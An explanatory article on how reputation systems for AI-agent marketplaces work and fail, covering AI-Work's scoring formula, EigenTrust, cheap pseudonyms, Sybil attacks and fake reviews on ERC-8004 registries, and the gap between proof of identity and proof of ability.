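The simplest score is an average, which ranks an agent with one success out of one above an agent with 190 out of 200. A common correction mixes in the market's average as if it were a few extra results. Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar (2026), in *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs*, use a score of this kind in AI-Work, a simulated labour market:

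score = (r + W × a) / (r + s + W)

Here r counts successes, s counts failures, a is the market average and W is the number of results the average counts as. Before adding each new result, the formula multiplies r and s by a forgetting factor λ, so older results count for less. With the main settings, λ = 0.85 and W = 1, even a very long record counts as only about 6.7 jobs.

If the market average is 70%, an established agent that is steadily right 90% of the time scores about 87%, while a newcomer scores 85% after one success. The correction is weak at these settings, so a selector should look at the number of results as well as the score.

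Neither kind of score depends on who gave the ratings. EigenTrust, which Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, designed for file-sharing networks, gives more weight to ratings from trusted members. Each member i first counts its good dealings with member j minus its bad ones, and treats a negative total as zero. It then divides these totals by their sum, which gives the shares cᵢⱼ. A member's trust is the sum of the shares it receives, each multiplied by the rater's own trust:

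tⱼ = Σ cᵢⱼ tᵢ, summed over all raters i

Suppose agents A, B and C hire each other. A has had eight good jobs from B and two from C, B has had five each from A and C, and C has had a hundred from B.

| Rater | Share given to A | Share given to B | Share given to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0 |

C can't gain influence by filing a hundred ratings, because its shares still add up to 1. Each agent starts with a trust of 1/3. After one round, A has 0.5 × 1/3 ≈ 0.17, B has 0.8 × 1/3 + 1 × 1/3 = 0.60, and C has 0.2 × 1/3 + 0.5 × 1/3 ≈ 0.23. After many more rounds, the values settle at about 0.24 for A, 0.48 for B and 0.29 for C.

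These numbers are shares of the network's trust, not success rates. B would come first whether it was right 95% of the time or 60%, so the planner can use them to rank agents but not to decide whether any of them is good enough. The method also assumes that members who provide good files rate others honestly. This assumption is less safe among competitors, since an excellent contract reviewer still profits from giving its rivals unfairly low ratings.

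### Shedding a bad record

The threat of a bad record does not deter an agent that can discard its record. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) analysed this problem with a repeated game in which players are paired at random and each chooses whether to cooperate. Two cooperators get 1 each and two cheats get nothing. A cheat who meets a cooperator gets 2, and the cooperator loses 1. In every round, newcomers replace a fixed share, α, of the players.

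If players can't change their names, they can cooperate with everyone except those who misbehaved in the previous round, and players gain nothing by cheating. If they can change names freely, a player can cheat, get a payoff of 2 and return as a newcomer whom everyone treats well. The whole community could prevent this by ending cooperation after a single offence, but then one cheater or one accidental move would end it for everyone.

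A sturdier arrangement makes newcomers pay dues. Established players exploit them some of the time, so that giving up an old name costs something. When 10% of players leave each round, a newcomer who meets an established player has to suffer this about 58% of the time. The average payoff per round is then

1 − α / (2 − α) = 1 − 0.1 / 1.9 ≈ 0.95

compared with 1 under fixed names. Friedman and Resnick prove that in a large population where players sometimes make mistakes, no stable arrangement does noticeably better. Honest newcomers have to bear some suspicion as long as names are cheap.

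In a registry, a newcomer's dues could be a discount or a period with only small jobs. Friedman and Resnick's result favours the discount, because the customer gains what the newcomer gives up, whereas holding back larger jobs benefits nobody. They also considered entry fees. A fee high enough to deter a rich cheat may shut out honest players with little money, and a single registration fee would do the same to small providers.

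Their preferred remedy is a name that each person can get only once in each market. An intermediary checks each applicant's identity, but encryption prevents it from learning which name the applicant gets. Other players can then distrust anyone without such a name. For AI agents, the name would have to belong to the provider, because one provider can create thousands of agents. Gatta and colleagues distinguish between an agent's identity in a protocol, which may be permanent, and the person or company that can be held responsible for the agent. A permanent registry entry is little use to a cheated customer if the provider can open another.

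### False identities that vouch for each other

A provider can also create identities to praise its own agents, which computer scientists call a Sybil attack. Suppose B in the EigenTrust example stops rating A and gives its whole share to C. Nobody now rates A, so A's trust falls to zero, and B and C together hold all the trust in the system.

Kamvar and colleagues counter this by naming a few members as trusted in advance and sending a fixed part of the trust back to them in every round. If A is the trusted member and gets 20% back each time, the result is 0.20 for A, 0.43 for B and 0.37 for C. B and C still do well because A rated them both highly. If A had found their work bad and given them nothing, they would have ended up with no trust. The defence therefore depends on the trusted members noticing bad work. In simulations where up to 70% of members supplied fake files without coordinating,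 about 10% of downloads were bad. With no malicious members, 5% would still have been bad because honest members made mistakes.

The largest body of evidence on false reviews of AI agents comes from ERC-8004, a proposed standard for registries on Ethereum and similar blockchains. Its reputation registry is a public review site where both people and agents can post. Each review has a number and up to two labels for what the number measures. An agent's owner can't review it, but can get around this by opening a second account. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every registration and review on three blockchains from the launch in early 2026 to 13 May.

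| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviews | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviews without evidence of a payment or task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as false identities | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no reviews left after removing flagged ones | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
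| Median cost of posting a review | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Xiong and colleagues flagged reviewers whose accounts had received their first money from a common source. Strangers can fund their accounts from the same exchange, so a shared source doesn't prove a common owner, and the flagged shares may be too high. But many of the linked accounts also moved through long lists of agents and left the same scores and labels, which looks automated. Among agents that also had unflagged reviews, the flagged reviews raised the median agent's score by 11 points on Ethereum and lowered it by about 9 on BNB Smart Chain.

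Scores are cheap to move because the registry's own summary is a plain average and almost any number is allowed. The most-reviewed agent had 1,552 reviews averaging 99.9, and a single review of about −155,000 would have brought its score down to zero. Limiting reviews to a scale of 0 to 100 would prevent that, but lifting n reviews with an average of m above a threshold τ would still take only

n × (τ − m) / (100 − τ)

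perfect reviews, rounded up. Four reviews averaging 80 need four more to reach 90, at a total cost of about one cent on Base. The typical agent needed just one. There is not much to steal yet, since the median agent on Base that could be matched to payments had received about 70 cents.

Xiong and colleagues recommend a median or trimmed average, a cap on each reviewer's influence, and proof of a real transaction behind every review. The median is much harder to shift than an ordinary average because an attacker needs about half of the reviews to control it, but it gives no protection when most of the reviews are false.

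A stronger defence starts from what the person asking already trusts. Traupman cites a proof that false identities can manipulate any system whose scores would stay the same if all the members swapped names. An attacker could copy the entire network using false accounts and give its own agent the most trusted agent's place in the copy. Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021), in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems*, credit Cheng and Friedman with showing that certain systems without this property are safe.

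One such method treats trust as flowing out from the selector through links of limited capacity, like water through pipes. If the only link between the planner's trusted agents and a provider's false accounts has a capacity of 2, those accounts can receive no more than 2 units of trust in total, whether there are ten or ten thousand of them. *AgentValve* (2026) applies this principle to payments, to limit how much money a buyer puts at risk because of a faked reputation.

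Agents can also be rated by past payments. Ranking them by the number of paid calls is easy to cheat, because a provider can pay itself. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) instead rates a provider by the chains of payments that connect it to a buyer's existing network. The researchers work at Circle, which issues a digital dollar used for such payments. Their data cover 66 million agent payments over 157 days, worth $6.1 million, or about nine cents each. In simulated attacks on the ratings seen by 813 buyers, manipulation cost 20% of what those buyers had spent, and was about 23 times harder than with a standard method that recommends what similar buyers chose. However, a payment for a review doesn't show that the review was right, and a lawyer's new planner has no payment history to start from.

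### Reviews that customers sell or fear to write

Real customers can also leave misleading records. Friedman and Resnick describe an eBay buyer who, after a deal went wrong, received a cheque for more than the purchase price and a request not to post a negative comment. They also report that eBay's founder had to urge users to post deserved criticism, which users apparently withheld for fear of a bad review in return.

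Suppose an agent succeeds at 80 of 100 jobs, and its provider pays half of the dissatisfied customers not to leave reviews. If all the other customers leave accurate reviews, the record shows 80 good results and 10 bad ones, a success rate of 89%. A selector that also knows the number of paid jobs can see that ten reviews are missing. It can then work out that the true rate is from 80%, if all ten of those jobs failed, to 90%, if they all succeeded.

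To reduce retaliation, a marketplace can hide reviews until both sides have written one or a deadline has passed. It can also let only customers write reviews. ERC-8004 publishes each reviewer's account, which helps anyone looking for false identities but also exposes honest critics to retaliation if they sell services themselves. It does protect against bribes to withdraw a review, because the registry marks withdrawn reviews as withdrawn and keeps them visible.

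### Newcomers and lucky leaders

A new agent has no record, and customers who hire only agents with good records will never give it one. AI-Work's formula starts newcomers close to the market average. This helps honest newcomers, but any agent with a below-average score could improve it by registering again. EigenTrust removes that incentive by starting newcomers at zero, and reserves a 10% chance of selection for members with no trust. A cheat with a ruined reputation is also eligible for that 10% chance, so it gains nothing by changing its name. A marketplace that verifies providers can be more generous to newcomers, because it can tell a new provider from an old one with a new name.

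Reputation can also turn early luck into a permanent lead. Kamvar and colleagues simulated 20 honest members of a file-sharing network. When downloaders always chose the most trusted member that had the file, one member came to supply almost everything it could, a different member in each run. When downloaders chose at random in proportion to trust, that member supplied 8% of the files in the published example, slightly above an equal share of 5%. Choosing this way let through no more fake files than always choosing the most trusted member.

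If some agents are better than others, spreading the work among them gives the lawyer fewer correct reviews, as does a lottery among short-listed candidates. A planner that is confident in its records should therefore try other agents less often than one whose favourite has completed only three jobs.

### AI-Work

AI-Work shows how reputation works when language models compete for jobs under it. In each round, an agent either bids or trains to improve a skill. In the main comparison of models, eight language models and two fixed strategies competed over 100 rounds with 16 jobs each, and an agent could do up to three jobs at once. Agents could see everyone's reputation but not their true skills. The platform ranked bids by

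reputation^0.6 × (price / budget)^−0.4

so an agent with a reputation of 60% had to charge about 54% of the price of a rival with 90% to rank equally. The table gives averages over ten runs for half of the competitors.

| Agent | Share of all earnings | Reputation (out of 5) | Winning price, relative to budget | Rounds spent training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15.0% | 3.34 | 55% | 2.9% |
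| GPT-5 | 14.2% | 2.80 | 74% | 1.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.9% | 3.36 | 73% | 13.0% |
| Fixed strategy: bid on the biggest jobs | 5.2% | 3.33 | 80% | 11.1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 3.7% | 2.68 | 86% | 0.0% |

A good reputation wasn't enough to win. The fixed strategy had almost the best reputation but one of the smallest shares, while GPT-5 earned nearly three times as much with a worse reputation. Price and job choice evidently mattered a great deal.

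Chiu and colleagues then gave GPT-5 agents different instructions and let them compete. Agents told to assess their own competitiveness took 14.8% of the market on average, compared with 10.2% for those without that instruction. Telling agents to study their rivals or to plan ahead helped less, adding about three points each. This suggests that an agent can profit from knowing its limits. But the agents used what they knew about themselves only to choose jobs, prices and training. They didn't tell customers how capable they were, so the experiment doesn't show that candid agents win more work.

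The conference abstract of *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* reports that agents that reason in these ways have higher reputations and profits. In the full results, agents given all three instructions had a lower average reputation than agents told only to think step by step (2.83 against 2.97), but a larger market share (14.3% against 9.7%).

To study concentration, the researchers simulated 100 agents that acted at random and measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all agents get the same and close to 1 if one gets everything. The coefficient was 0.70 with one type of job and 0.24 with 64 types. AI-Work keeps a separate reputation for each type, so agents could lead in different niches. For the lawyer, separate scores for short contracts and heavily amended ones would be more informative and could also let different agents lead in each. Inequality also grew when agents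 could take on more jobs at once.

*Reputation systems and recruitment in online labor markets* (2020) used simulated freelancers to study platforms for human workers. It builds on earlier findings that reputation systems tend to produce a few big winners whose lead no longer reflects their ability. Contrary to the paper's hypothesis, better information about workers could increase inequality. One possible reason is that clients with better information agree more often about whom to hire. This concentration could go further among AI agents, because a provider can run more copies of a popular agent, while a popular freelancer eventually runs out of hours. AI-Work had no human workers to compare the agents with.

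In most of the experiments, agents earned a flat fee, so good work benefited them only by improving their later reputation. When Chiu and colleagues tied pay to quality, the average benefit to clients rose from 0.31 to 0.66 across a range of settings, though part of that increase may come from clients paying less for poor work. Training also increased in most settings, but not all. Reputation alone seems to have given agents too little reason to improve.

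All this happened under unusually good conditions. AI-Work calculated reputations from agents' real performance, gave every agent a starting record and tested many of those that failed to win work. Chiu and colleagues did not model false reviews or collusion, and no agent could change its name.

### Records that outlive the model

An agent's track record may come from a system that its provider has since changed. Suppose an agent gets 180 of 200 contracts right, then its provider switches to a cheaper model that is right half the time. After ten more contracts, the agent's plain average is still about 88%. AI-Work's formula, with a market average of 70%, would lower the agent's score from 87% to about 59%. But the formula's score is less steady, and luck alone typically moves the score of an agent that is right 90% of the time by about seven points either way.

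A registry could instead start a new record for every declared version and show the old one beside it. That would be fairer to a provider that has improved its agent, but it would also let one that has ruined its reputation start over just by declaring a new version. The old record should therefore stay visible, and the planner should use it to estimate the new version's quality until new results come in.

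A track record can also pass to a new owner. An ERC-8004 identity is a token that its owner can sell. The registry clears the payment address when the token changes owners, but the reviews stay with the identity, so a buyer could acquire a good reputation that someone else earned. A selector can check the transfer history and give less weight to reviews from before the last sale.

### Proof of identity and proof of ability

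Identity schemes establish who a record belongs to, but providers may be tempted to present them as evidence of quality. The Agent Name Service, a 2025 proposal modelled on the internet's domain names, would give agents readable names backed by digital certificates. With such a certificate, the planner can be sure that it has reached the agent it looked up, but an incompetent agent can also hold a valid certificate.

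| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate for a name | The agent holds the key that goes with the name | Whether the agent does good work |
| ERC-8004 identity | Which account controls the entry | Who owns the account, and whether the agent runs at all |
| Payment | Money moved from one account to another | Whether one person owns both, and whether the work was right |
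| Review | An account posted a score | Whether the reviewer was ever a customer |
| Graded job | How the agent did on that job | How it will do on other jobs or after an update |

So far, ERC-8004 has provided much more information about agents' identities than evidence of their abilities. *From Agent Identity to Agent Economy* (2026), a study of ERC-8004 agents on Ethereum, calls adoption "registration-heavy but operationally shallow". *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, an analysis on an Ethereum research forum, found little sign that agents systematically review each other, though it may have missed some agents' reviews because an agent can post from an ordinary account and look like a person.

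The review numbers are also hard to interpret. ERC-8004 lets reviewers record anything from a star rating to response time or revenue, and reviewers use different scales even under the same label. On Ethereum, scores labelled "review" had a median of 4 and a maximum of 100, because some reviewers marked out of 5 and others out of 100. Xiong and colleagues propose a fixed unit and range for each label. Some services already calculate their own scores from cleaned-up data, but those scores help only the selectors that use them.

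The standard also provides for a third registry, in which independent validators would record checks of an agent's work. Of everything in the standard, this registry is closest to what the lawyer needs to know, but by mid-May 2026 Xiong and colleagues had found no working copy of the registry on any of the three blockchains.
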